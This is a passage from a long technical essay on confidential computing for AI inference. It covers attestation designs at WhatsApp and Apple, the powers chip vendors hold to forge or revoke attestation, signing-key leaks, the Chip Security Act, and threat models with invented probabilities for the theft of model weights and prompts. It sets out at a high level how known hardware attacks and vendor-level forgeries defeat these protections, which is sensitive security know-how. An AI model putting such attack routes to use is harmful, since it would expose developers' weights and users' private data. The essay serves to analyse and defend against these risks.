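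Meta's attested connection is a variant of the withdrawn proposal, according to the NCC Group audit. This alone does not make WhatsApp vulnerable, because Meta's VMs create a new key for each connection request and include the phone's nonce. An impostor would have to extract the key from a running VM in time to use it on that connection. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value computed from the handshake messages, and points to another IETF draft that does so.

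### Apple's chips and Google's servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. At first it ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple designed and certified the processors, wrote the software and guarded the buildings, so no separate vendor could vouch for the servers.

Apple also promised to publish the software images and record each one in a public log, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers running software in that log. In its original description of the system, Apple said it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors a further inspection at the data centre. Requests travel through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple, so an attacker can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to a compromised server.

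With this design, users don't have to trust AMD, Intel or Nvidia. iPhone owners also have to trust Apple little more than they already do, since their phones handle everything they type. But if Apple wanted to read requests, or a government compelled it to, it would not need another company's help to produce a false report. Researchers can inspect the published images for flaws in the approved software. They can't use the images to confirm that a server is running that software, because the evidence for this comes from a chip that Apple also makes.

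In June 2026 Apple gave up part of this independence. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on 8 June that some requests would go to Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Nvidia identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. Apple still uses the servers with its own chips.

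Apple doesn't rely only on TDX and Nvidia's attestation for this deployment. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. An attacker with a copied Intel key, as in TEE.fail, could forge the TDX quote but would still lack the second piece of evidence.

If the second piece comes from Titan, as the list of hardware suggests, the arrangement is strong against an outsider who has broken one vendor's chip but weaker against Google, which makes Titan and has unlimited physical access to the Intel processors.

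Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so a processor that an attacker bought elsewhere should not pass as part of it. Apple includes the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base and applies the same publication rules to them as to the software inside the VM. Most confidential computing excludes the host, and the attacks on AMD's Reverse Map Table showed that this is risky. Apple's approach gives researchers much more code to inspect, but an attacker who altered the host would have to get past a separate check on it.

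Apple wrote in June that the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually during a summer preview. It promised to publish all the program files, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and issue a fuller technical guide later in the year. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), both of Google, wrote that the platform meets Apple's security and transparency goals. Google helped build the platform, so their judgement carries less weight than the published audits of WhatsApp's system, which also list the flaws they found.

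### Who owns the machine, and where it stands

An attestation report doesn't show who has the chip or where it is. Meta's log and Apple's ledger are both attempts to make up for this, and other organisations are working on more general solutions.

Google offers a way to check that a TDX machine is one of its own. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, describes how the check works. Intel's certificate for each machine contains a unique platform number, which the verifier takes from the quote and looks up in a public registry of Google's confidential servers. An attacker who has copied the key from a machine at home can't use a Google machine's number, because Intel's signature ties the number to the key.

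*Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds a second signature from hardware that the data centre's owner controls, such as a TPM. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, Intel has announced its own scheme against physical attacks, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. An alliance of companies also runs a shared register of machines. zkVerify (2025), a member, says that several members check and sign each entry, using audits and site visits, and that no member can change the register alone.

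| Record | Who vouches for the machine | Who could still deceive the user |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's log of chip certificates | Meta; Cloudflare only signs the entry | Meta, by adding a chip whose key it has extracted |
| Apple's hardware ledger | Apple | Google, by tampering with listed machines and forging Titan's evidence |
| Google's host registry | Google | Google, or an employee who copies a listed machine's key |
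| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre's owner | The owner |
| The alliance's register | Several member companies | Someone who tampers with a machine between visits |

These records protect well against outsiders, who would have to get into a guarded building or bribe someone who works there, but much less against the company that owns the building. That company can open its own servers and, in most of these schemes, also decides what goes on the list.

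*Proof of Cloud* accepts this openly. It treats the data centre as a disinterested third party that both sides trust, reasoning that a cloud company caught attacking its customers' machines would lose too much business. That is plausible for a blockchain network, where the person suspected of cheating rents a server from Google and Google has no stake in the outcome. The developer with valuable weights is in a different position, because it wants to keep out the company that rents it the server. So is the WhatsApp user, whose messages go to a data centre that Meta owns.

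For these users, somebody other than the owner has to inspect the machines. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta bring in outside parties to check its physical controls and seal its servers. An attacker could install a DDRop interposer in minutes between inspections, so the seals and switches have to work then too.

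## What a vendor could do without any break

Seals and inspections restrain the server's owner, but not the chip vendor, whose keys and services determine whether the server passes its check. In every attack described so far, the attacker had to get past protections that Intel, AMD or Nvidia had built. A vendor could get many of the same results by using the keys and services it already controls. It might do so willingly or under a government order, or an intruder might take over its signing systems without its knowledge.

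The vendor would usually need a partner who controls the machine in the operator's building that receives the developer's weights, because a false report only gets the key broker to release the decryption key to that machine. An exception is microcode that makes random numbers predictable, like Google's test update for AMD processors, which could expose the key to anyone who records the network traffic.

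| Power | What it gives | Whom it can reach | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign altered firmware or microcode | Access to protected memory, or false measurements | One server, if someone installs it there | Anyone who gets a copy of the file |
| Issue false reference values | Approval of altered firmware | Everyone, or one customer | Customers who compare the values they received |
| Certify a key held in software | Forged reports from any computer | One customer | Someone with an earlier certificate for the same chip |
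| Compute a real chip's key | Forged reports in that chip's name | One customer | Probably nobody |
| Return a false verdict | Approval of one machine | One customer | A customer who checks the evidence again |
| Revoke a chip | Refusal of that chip | One machine | Its user, at the next check |
| Close a service | Refusal of every machine that depends on it | Everyone, or one account | Everyone affected |

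### Powers that open a server

AMD's endorsement keys depend on the firmware's version number and not its contents, so a second, malicious version 29 of the SEV firmware for Milan would produce the same attestation report as the original. Nvidia's GPU reports list measurements of the firmware, so altered firmware would fail the check unless Nvidia also issued matching reference values.

Signing malicious firmware is risky for the vendor because the signature identifies the signer. A researcher who found the file could show it to anyone, and the vendor would have to admit either that it had signed the file or that it had lost control of its key. But customers rarely see the firmware on a rented server, so the most likely person to find the file is an employee of an operator that isn't part of the scheme.

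False reference values are easier to hide, because Nvidia's service could return them to only one customer. The signature would be valid, so that customer's verifier would accept them. Customers could detect this if they had kept the files they received and compared those for the same version.

A vendor could also certify a key that exists only in software. The holder could then forge reports on any computer, as TEE.fail did. A careful vendor would issue the certificate in the name of one of the operator's chips, to get past a broker that has a list of them. Anyone who had kept that chip's earlier certificate would see two keys for the same chip and version.

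Intel and AMD may be able to forge a report without a false certificate. Intel keeps a copy of each chip's root provisioning key. AMD can issue certificates for firmware versions that do not exist yet, which suggests that it holds the chip's secret or something derived from it. Either company could therefore probably compute a real server's signing key and forge a report that matches the server's real certificate, leaving the customer with nothing to compare it with.

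An attestation service can return a false result. When Intel checks several GPUs through Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), the token has one true-or-false field that summarizes the results for all of them. Intel calls it the primary field for a customer's policy to check. The token also lists the findings for each GPU, but Nvidia signs those too. Intel could likewise falsify the processor's part of the token. Running a local verifier on the same evidence would expose a false result, but hardly any customers who pay for a service to avoid that work will do it every time.

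Nvidia has to know who sent a request to give a particular customer a false answer. Intel strongly recommends that customers supply their own NRAS access key in production, because Nvidia does not guarantee availability without one. Intel forwards this key with the GPU's evidence, so Nvidia can presumably link the request to an account. A developer who distrusts Nvidia would be safer checking the evidence locally and downloading the reference values through a network address that doesn't identify them.

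### Powers that shut a server out

A vendor can stop a service by revoking a certificate, but this doesn't give anyone the weights. If Nvidia revokes a GPU's certificate, the GPU can still compute, but the key broker will refuse the server at its next check. The customer notices immediately and can ask for a reason, although Nvidia doesn't have to give a true one.

Intel's sample token shows that the verifier includes a fresh random number when it asks Nvidia about a certificate's status, and that Nvidia's answer must contain that number. Nvidia therefore prepares each answer separately and could tell one customer that a chip is good and another that the same chip is revoked. It would be more dangerous for Nvidia to keep answering "good" for a chip whose key it knew had been stolen.

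Closing a service affects everyone who depends on it, as when Intel shut its older attestation service in April 2025. Stored copies of Nvidia's reference values would help only for a time, because the certificates behind them expire. In Intel's sample, the certificate for the GPU's VBIOS values expires in October 2027 and the one for the driver values in December 2027. If Nvidia stopped renewing them, a verifier that enforces expiry dates would eventually reject unchanged, healthy GPUs. Nvidia could also cut off one customer by withdrawing that customer's access key, since requests without a key may be limited.

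### Signing keys that thieves have taken

Companies do lose signing keys. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and later published stolen files, including two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals soon used them to sign malware. These keys do not sign attestation reports, and as far as is publicly known, Lapsus$ took no attestation keys.

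The 2023 leak came from a business partner, MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops. A ransomware group stole MSI's data and published private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a computer's BIOS before running it. Binarly, a firmware security company, counted 116 affected MSI products. Each machine has a fingerprint of the manufacturer's key in its fuses, so MSI could not replace the key in computers it had already sold. Intel pointed out that manufacturers generate these keys, which are not Intel's own signing keys. This leak didn't include attestation keys either. But a similar leak from a server maker would help an operator or a thief install an altered BIOS, which is how the Fabricked attack on AMD servers begins.

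Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that intruders were active on Brev, Nvidia's cloud platform for software developers, between 4 and 20 October 2026. The intruders may have obtained SSH keys that Brev uses to log in to customers' virtual machines. Nvidia replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It has not disclosed how the attackers got in or how far they went, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Biztonsági incidens érte az NVIDIA Brev platformját* (2026). Neither report mentions attestation keys, but a login key can be just as damaging to a customer, because someone who logs in to a confidential VM is inside the part that memory encryption protects.

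Two later claims remain unconfirmed. On 23 November Fadilpašić (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach*, reported that a group called The Gentlemen had put Nvidia on its leak site. Naprys (2026), in *NVIDIA Hit with a massive 650GB data theft claim by INC Ransom*, described a 3 December claim by another group, INC Ransom, that it had 650 GB of Nvidia's data, including engineering files. Even without keys, engineering files could help someone look for flaws in closed firmware.

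The three confirmed incidents are weak evidence of how well the vendors guard their root keys, because companies normally keep such keys on separate hardware with much stricter access. But the incidents do show that a customer has to consider the vendor's security as well as its intentions.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor safety risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia developed to comply with US export rules for China. This was the first formal complaint by a government about possible hidden controls in Nvidia's AI chips. The US government had blocked the H20's sale in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons.

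Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reported that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking. According to TRT World, the regulator based the summons on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws.

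Nvidia denied the allegation in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), writing that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia accepted software for monitoring and updates if the customer knows about it and agrees.

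The accusation remains unproven. No one has publicly shown that an H20 can be disabled remotely, and the regulator had an interest in the dispute because China wants its companies to depend less on American chips. Nvidia's denial is also hard to check, because the H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, on which Gu's team found readable control registers that Nvidia has not documented.

Even if the denial is completely true, Nvidia still has considerable control over a confidential AI service. It can stop the service without any secret circuit, by revoking the GPUs it runs on or refusing to answer attestation requests.

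### Location verification

The American proposals that the Chinese regulator mentioned are real. In 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting. The second idea would amount to a kill switch. The bill that followed, the Chip Security Act, was introduced on 15 May 2025 and concentrated on location. It would require chip makers to include technology that verifies where their chips are, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

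*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the draft did not require kill switches and that it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left more invasive controls, such as slowing a chip down, to a later study. This might reassure a foreign buyer only a little, since Congress could add such controls after the study.

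Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026, the required mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that periodic inspections could meet the requirement instead of location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the bill became law to require it. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

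The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that working prototypes run on H100s and that Nvidia has called software-based location checks technically feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had agreed privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

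In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was still a proposal, but probably close to passing. Lawmakers wanted to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing had objected to the three measures in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval they needed before being added to the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but Congress had not yet released the final text.

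Without waiting for the law, Nvidia presented an optional monitoring service for data-centre owners in December 2025, now called Fleet Intelligence. It repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. TechSpot noted that the software can show where each GPU is operating but can't disable it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use the service. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

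The tool that was optional in 2025 became compulsory for some foreign companies within a year, without any change to the chips. This weakens Nvidia's emphasis on the customer's consent, because a cloud company that refuses the tool may lose access to Nvidia's products, but it doesn't contradict what Nvidia wrote about hardware.

Fleet Intelligence also confirms the GPUs' identity and firmware with NRAS and Nvidia's reference values (NVIDIA). The same infrastructure therefore helps developers decide whether to trust a server and helps the US government monitor exports. The two uses do not yet overlap on the same machine, because Nvidia limits this attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not running in confidential computing mode (NVIDIA, *RPM Installation*).

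### Which governments can give orders

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California, so American courts and agencies have jurisdiction over all three. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a roughly 10 percent stake in Intel, without a board seat. Adding a second American vendor protects a customer against a flaw in one company's chip, but not against orders from a government with authority over both. The same is true of Apple's two roots of trust on Google's servers.

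It is unclear whether a US court could make a vendor sign false firmware. The nearest precedent is from 2016, when a court ordered Apple to write and sign iPhone software that would let the FBI guess a dead gunman's passcode. Apple challenged the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone. No higher court ruled on the question. That dispute was public, but US law can forbid a company to disclose certain national-security orders.

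Other governments have some influence too. Taiwan has authority over the factories where TSMC makes most of AMD's and Nvidia's advanced chips, and any country can set conditions for selling chips there, as China's summons showed. A foreign regulator can threaten a vendor's sales but would find it harder to compel employees in California to use a signing key.

An American developer has less reason to worry that a US court will compel the vendor, because the court could order the developer itself to hand over its model or its customers' data. The developer would at least know about that order and could contest it. A French hospital can avoid American cloud companies by renting a server from a French one, but that server still presents certificates from Intel or AMD. If the hospital chose confidential computing to keep its data out of reach of American law, it can't remove the risk that comes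 from the vendor.

Foreign customers also have more reason to fear losing service. The H20 went from legal to blocked and back to legal within about three months, and Nvidia says it now applies the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide. There is no public evidence that the US government has ordered a vendor to revoke a foreign customer's attestation certificates. Still, a customer in a country that might face sanctions would be unwise to run a hospital or a power grid on servers that need an American company's approval to restart.

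### No known case of a deliberate false report

The vendors' best argument for being trusted is that cheating would be against their own interest. Each sells chips to many of the world's largest companies, and proof that it had vouched for a fake machine would damage a business worth far more than almost any secret it could help steal. Independent researchers also examine the products constantly. AMD has published the source code for some of its SEV firmware, and Nvidia has done the same for its kernel drivers. Publishing code makes it riskier for a vendor to include a hidden function, but a customer still has to establish that the signed file on the server was built from that code.

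As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of Intel, AMD or Nvidia deliberately vouching for a false attestation report. The nearest cases are Intel's service approving the Foreshadow researchers' false quotes, which it had no way to detect, and Intel's year-long grace period for unpatched machines, which is a published policy.

How reassuring the lack of known misuse is depends on whether anybody would have noticed it. Suppose a vendor had misused one of its powers five times. If each misuse had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, the chance of all five staying secret would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If each had only a 2 percent chance of becoming public, the chance would be 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. The 50 and 2 percent figures are invented, but false reference values sent to everyone would be closer to the 50 percent case, and one forged report for one customer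 would be closer to the 2 percent case.

The clean record is therefore good evidence against widespread abuse, but only weak evidence that no vendor has carefully targeted a few victims. Public logs of certificates and reference values, similar to Meta's log of its software, would make abuse easier to discover if verifiers rejected anything that wasn't in them. They would not expose a vendor that had computed a real chip's key, because it would have nothing new to log.

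## Comparing trust in the operator with trust in the chip vendor

A developer that rents an ordinary server trusts the operator with its model weights. If the server is confidential, the developer relies on the chip vendor to keep the operator from reading them. The breaks of the past eight years are the best evidence of how well vendors do this. In the table below, the time to repair is the time between the researchers' report and the vendor sending its main fix to server makers, unless the entry gives another period.

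| Case | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Does one break work against other machines? | Can firmware repair it? | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (Intel, 2018) | Software on the host | Enclave data, attestation key | Yes, with the copied key | Yes | Public after 7 months; keys revoked by 2020 |
| SGAxe (Intel, 2020) | Software on the host | Attestation key | Yes, with the copied key | Yes | About 6 months from new microcode to rejection of the old key |
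| Gemini Lake (Intel, 2024–2026) | Physical, one chip | Fused secret | Yes, with false reports in that chip's name | No | Never |
| Voltage attack (AMD, 2021) | Physical, any chip of the right generation | VM memory, chip secret | Yes, with the copied secret | No | Never, for chips already sold |
| Microcode check (AMD, 2025) | Administrator rights on the host | Control of microcode | No | Yes | About 3 months |
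| Fabricked (AMD, 2026) | Hypervisor and BIOS | VM memory, false reports | No | Yes | About 4 months |
| BreakFAST (AMD, 2026) | Hypervisor | VM memory, false reports | No | Yes | Up to 7.5 months |
| Mior (AMD, 2026) | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device | VM memory, false reports | No | Yes | Full fix due in December 2026 |
| GA100 (Nvidia, 2026) | Software or physical, by the card's owner | Control of the GPU, but no customer data | No | The software flaw, yes; the fuse flaw, probably not | Unknown |
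| Battering RAM (Intel and AMD, 2025) | Physical, plus host software | Enclave data on Intel, false reports on AMD | No | No | No fix planned |
| TEE.fail (Intel and AMD, 2025) | Physical, plus host software | Certification key on Intel, a VM's own keys on AMD | Yes on Intel | No | No fix planned |
| DDRop (Intel and AMD, 2026) | One physical visit, plus hypervisor and BIOS | VM memory and false reports on Intel | No | Only in part, with a stricter setting on Intel | No full fix |

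In nearly every case, the attacker controlled the host software or owned the chip. An operator already does both, so the record of attacks looks much worse to a customer who distrusts the operator than to one who fears outsiders.

The cases differ most in how widely one break applies. Keysight calls the theft of an attestation key a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack. With Fabricked or DDRop, the attacker has to repeat the work on every server.

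Vendors fixed most of the software flaws within three to eight months but have not fixed most of the physical ones. A flaw is permanent if it exposes a secret fused into the chip or lies in a circuit that the vendor can't change, whether the attack uses software or physical access. AMD fixed BadRAM with a firmware update, even though the attack requires a tampered memory module. No update can replace the Milan chip secret that Shen and Qin extracted with software.

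The repair times also exclude the time the operator takes to install the fix, and Intel's default check accepts unpatched machines for another year.

The number of rows for each company doesn't reliably show which one is safest. Nobody has reported extracting a device key from Nvidia's newer GPUs, but few people have tried. According to XCA, the researchers' website on the AMD attacks, it is unknown whether Intel and Arm chips have flaws like BreakFAST, because their internal connections have been studied less.

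### Six adversaries

Confidential computing helps most against a remote intruder who has taken over the host. Such an intruder could copy the weights from an ordinary server's memory, but on a confidential server they also need a working software attack, because they can't plug a device into the memory bus remotely. Like the developer, the operator wants the intruder out, and it has good reason to install fixes quickly.

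Weights are harder for this intruder to copy out than a prompt. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection would take about four and a half hours, and an operator that monitors outgoing traffic might notice. A prompt is only a few kilobytes, but the intruder has to be there when it arrives, whereas the weights stay in memory all day.

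The white paper also warns that thieves could copy the encrypted weights from storage and wait for a way to decrypt them. They would then need only the decryption key, which is even smaller than a prompt.

A cloud administrator has the same control as the intruder, plus more time and the power to postpone updates. ANSSI calls confidential computing the only hardware protection currently sold against such a person, but concludes that it is "not secure enough" against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. ANSSI cites attacks in which the hypervisor interrupts a VM at chosen moments to change what its software does, or runs it one instruction at a time to look for patterns.

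Vendors do not promise to stop all of these attacks. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* excludes those in which a malicious hypervisor spies on a VM through features that divide up the cache and memory bandwidth. Such attacks need no physical access, so the vendors' exclusions are broader than the debate about memory devices suggests.

An administrator might not have to attack the chip. Developers often keep their decryption keys in the cloud company's key-management service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit that service's access rules can give themselves the key to the weights. An administrator could also restart an old version of the developer's software that has a known bug, if the key-management service still accepts that version. The developer can avoid the first problem by running its own key broker, as the developer in this example does,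 but ANSSI notes that an outage at either the broker or the cloud company then stops the AI service.

The administrator can read a particular person's prompt only by getting it sent to a machine they control. Anonymous routing makes this difficult, but a badly designed connection can make it easier. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists WhatsApp's system among those affected by the attested TLS flaw, although an attacker targeting that system would also need a key from a running VM.

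A data centre technician can reach the memory modules but usually can't control the hypervisor. TEE.fail and DDRop require both, so a technician usually can't carry out either attack alone. Memory encryption also protects against cold-boot attacks, in which a thief reads what is left in a memory module after the power goes off. The greater risk to the developer is a technician who works with an administrator, or a small operator where one person does both jobs. A successful attack on one server exposes the model's complete weights, but only a random share of the prompts if the service uses anonymous routing.

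A state that can compel the operator can order administrators and technicians to cooperate and keep quiet about it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay in favour of such systems, argues that no subpoena can compel access to users' queries. This is true of an order to hand over stored records, because an operator that never had the prompts in readable form can't produce them, but an order to install an interposer or alter the BIOS could still expose them.

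A new order from the state comes too late to obtain a prompt sent last month if the service deleted it after answering. The model weights will still be on the server next month, so the state has more time to obtain them. ANSSI tells users who fear targeted attacks by their cloud provider to choose one they trust, or to use their own hardware and guard it.

Neither remedy works against a state that can compel the vendor, because the developer's own servers contain the same chips. The state would still need a partner with access to the server. Turning on confidential computing adds little risk, since an ordinary server also accepts microcode signed by the vendor. The developer is worse off only if it relies on the protection to put model weights somewhere it otherwise wouldn't. The vendor may be especially useful to a state that wants one foreigner's prompts, because a single targeted false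 attestation report would probably stay secret.

A dishonest employee of the vendor has less power than a state, and the vendor wants to catch them. But the employee doesn't need to steal a signing key if they know about an unrepaired flaw. AMD knew about Fabricked for more than eight months before it published its bulletin. Until the fixes arrived, an employee could have sold the details to someone at a cloud company. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider attackers who alter the vendor's source code or tamper with hardware before delivery. An insider might take these risks for valuable weights, but almost certainly not for an ordinary person's prompt.

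### A second vendor can add a way in

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that in any given year there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker in the operator's position has a working break of the processor, and a 5 percent chance of one for the GPU. Assume that the two are independent. The weights are readable in both chips, so either break is enough:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5 percent

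If only the GPU could read the weights, the chance would be 5 percent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the GPU can obtain the key and the processor passes on data it can't read. The developer could then leave the processor's vendor out of its calculation, but Nvidia's current products need a protected processor.

A second vendor helps if the attacker has to defeat both. Apple, for example, requires evidence from two independent roots of trust for its Google servers. With the same invented figures, the chance that an attacker could forge both pieces of evidence would be 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. But this requirement doesn't stop an attacker who reads data out of a genuine server without forging evidence.

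Whether the trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how likely someone at the operator is to attempt an attack. For example, the chance of an attempt might be 0.2 percent a year at a trusted operator and 5 percent at a cheaper, less trusted one.

| Choice | Chance of an attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Chance of losing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted operator, ordinary server | 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
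| Trusted operator, confidential server | 0.2% | 14.5% | 0.03% |
| Doubtful operator, ordinary server | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Doubtful operator, confidential server | 5% | 14.5% | 0.7% |
| Doubtful operator, confidential server with a known, unrepaired break | 5% | 100% | 5% |

At either operator, confidential computing cuts the risk to about a seventh, even though it means trusting two vendors. The possibility that a vendor is dishonest adds little risk, because the vendor usually needs a partner at the operator, and that partner could have taken the weights alone from an ordinary server.

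If the developer moves to the doubtful operator because of the technology, the risk rises to 0.7 percent, more than three times the risk on an ordinary server at the trusted operator. The move would reduce the risk only if the chance of a working break were below 4 percent (0.2 divided by 5). Nobody knows the real chance, but researchers published at least seven software attacks on SEV-SNP in less than two years, so 4 percent looks optimistic for AMD servers.

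The calculation also slightly underestimates the risk that remains with confidential computing, because it assumes that an operator's decision to attack is independent of whether a working break exists. An operator that learns of a working break has more reason to try.

### One flaw at many operators

A thief working at one cloud company can usually steal only from that company's customers, whereas a flaw in a vendor's chips, firmware or attestation service can expose confidential computing customers at every cloud company that relies on them.

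To use invented figures again, suppose ten hospitals each use a different operator, and each operator has a 2 percent chance per year of stealing its hospital's data. If the thefts are independent, an average of 0.2 hospitals lose their data each year, and the chance that all ten lose it in the same year is practically zero. Now suppose all ten rely on the same model of processor, and there is a 2 percent chance per year that dishonest staff at every operator exploit a flaw in it before the fix arrives. The average is still 0.2, but a health ministry would be right to consider this situation worse, because there is now a 2 percent chance that all ten lose their data at once.

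The result is different for a developer that has put the same weights with all ten operators, because one theft does as much damage as ten. With independent operators, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent

With the shared flaw it is 2 percent. The developer might therefore accept a shared risk that a regulator would want to avoid.

Some weaknesses affect several chip generations or more than one vendor. Several generations of AMD server chips share the Infinity Fabric. TEE.fail extended the earlier attack to platforms including Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 (Intel, 2025). AMD's memory encryption has the same basic weakness, so changing vendor doesn't remove it.

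Dividing the servers between Intel and AMD helps protect prompts but not model weights. Each prompt goes to one server, so a flaw in one vendor's processor exposes only some of the prompts. Every server has the weights, so a thief can attack whichever processor is easier to break. If several operators use processors with the same flaw, someone at each operator has to exploit it, unless a copied key lets one thief pose as many protected servers.

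### The vendors' case and the cost in speed

The vendors' best argument is that, without their products, an operator can read everything. Confidential computing takes that ability away from most of the operator's staff, and customers can check which fixes a server has. The Confidential Computing Consortium only set out to make attacks uneconomic, and a company can reasonably buy protection that an expert could defeat.

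The alternatives to TEEs are also poor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) argues that TEEs are currently the only practical way to protect a running language model. Computing on encrypted data can be up to 10,000 times slower than computing on unencrypted data, and watermarks help an owner recognise a stolen model but do not prevent the theft.

| Measured by | Hardware and work | Performance lost |
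|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor with TDX or SGX, serving a model without a GPU | Under 10% of throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Two Intel processors with TDX, without a GPU | 12 to 24% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, serving a model | 4 to 8% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Blackwell B200, serving models with well-configured software | 1 to 3% of throughput |
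| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13% |
| NVIDIA | Blackwell Ultra, serving one large model | 1.0 to 7.5% of throughput |

NVIDIA advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance in confidential mode. The average loss across the fourteen settings in its own results is about 4 percent, so 98 percent is close to the best case. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they explain the slowdown in detail. Each piece of work the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 pieces separately at every step, confidential mode made the program 2.4 times slower. When the researchers combined the pieces into one, the program was only 4 percent slower. The GPU's own calculations took no longer, and energy use did not rise.

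Losing a few percent of computing speed can cost much less than the expected loss from theft that it prevents. Suppose a developer's weights are worth $100 million and it spends $20 million a year on computing. If confidential computing cuts the yearly chance of theft from 2 percent to 0.29 percent, it avoids an expected loss of $1.71 million a year, while a 3 percent loss of speed costs $600,000. The amounts are invented, and they leave out the cost of the engineers who set up and maintain the attestation, which ANSSI describes as difficult work with immature tools.

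The vendors' case is weakest on the Consortium's own economic test. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning a large model at tens of millions of dollars, while the parts for a DDRop device cost $159. The vendors could reply that equipment is the smallest expense, because the thief also needs skilled people and a cloud company that is caught could lose most of its customers. That reply is good for a large cloud company acting on its own, but much weaker if a government orders the theft and protects the company from the consequences. The Consortium's test is probably met for an ordinary person's prompt.

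### The researchers' case

The critics' main objection, raised by HD Moore and in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), is that vendors sell protection from the operator but exclude attacks that use physical access. ANSSI writes that providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running software on one's own premises. For that to be true, confidential computing would have to resist physical attacks.

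The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes between memory encryption, proof of which software is running, and custody of the machine. Intel and AMD sell the first two, but the post explains that a customer who sees a successful check can easily and mistakenly assume that it covers custody too.

The blog Unmitigated Risk traces the trouble to SGX's history. Intel designed SGX to protect films and other copyrighted content on single-user desktop computers, and the industry later adapted it for clouds where strangers share a processor. This history helps explain the attacks through shared caches. It doesn't explain the attacks on memory, because film companies also had to protect their content from the computer's owner, and the desktop version of SGX had the freshness check that Intel later dropped.

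The critics are right about what the vendors have promised, but that doesn't mean customers are better off without the technology. Even ANSSI advises customers to turn on confidential VMs where they are available, and considers this a net benefit in most cases. But it tells them not to rely on the technology if they consider the operator hostile. This fits the invented example, where the danger came from choosing a worse operator.

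### One layer around the weights

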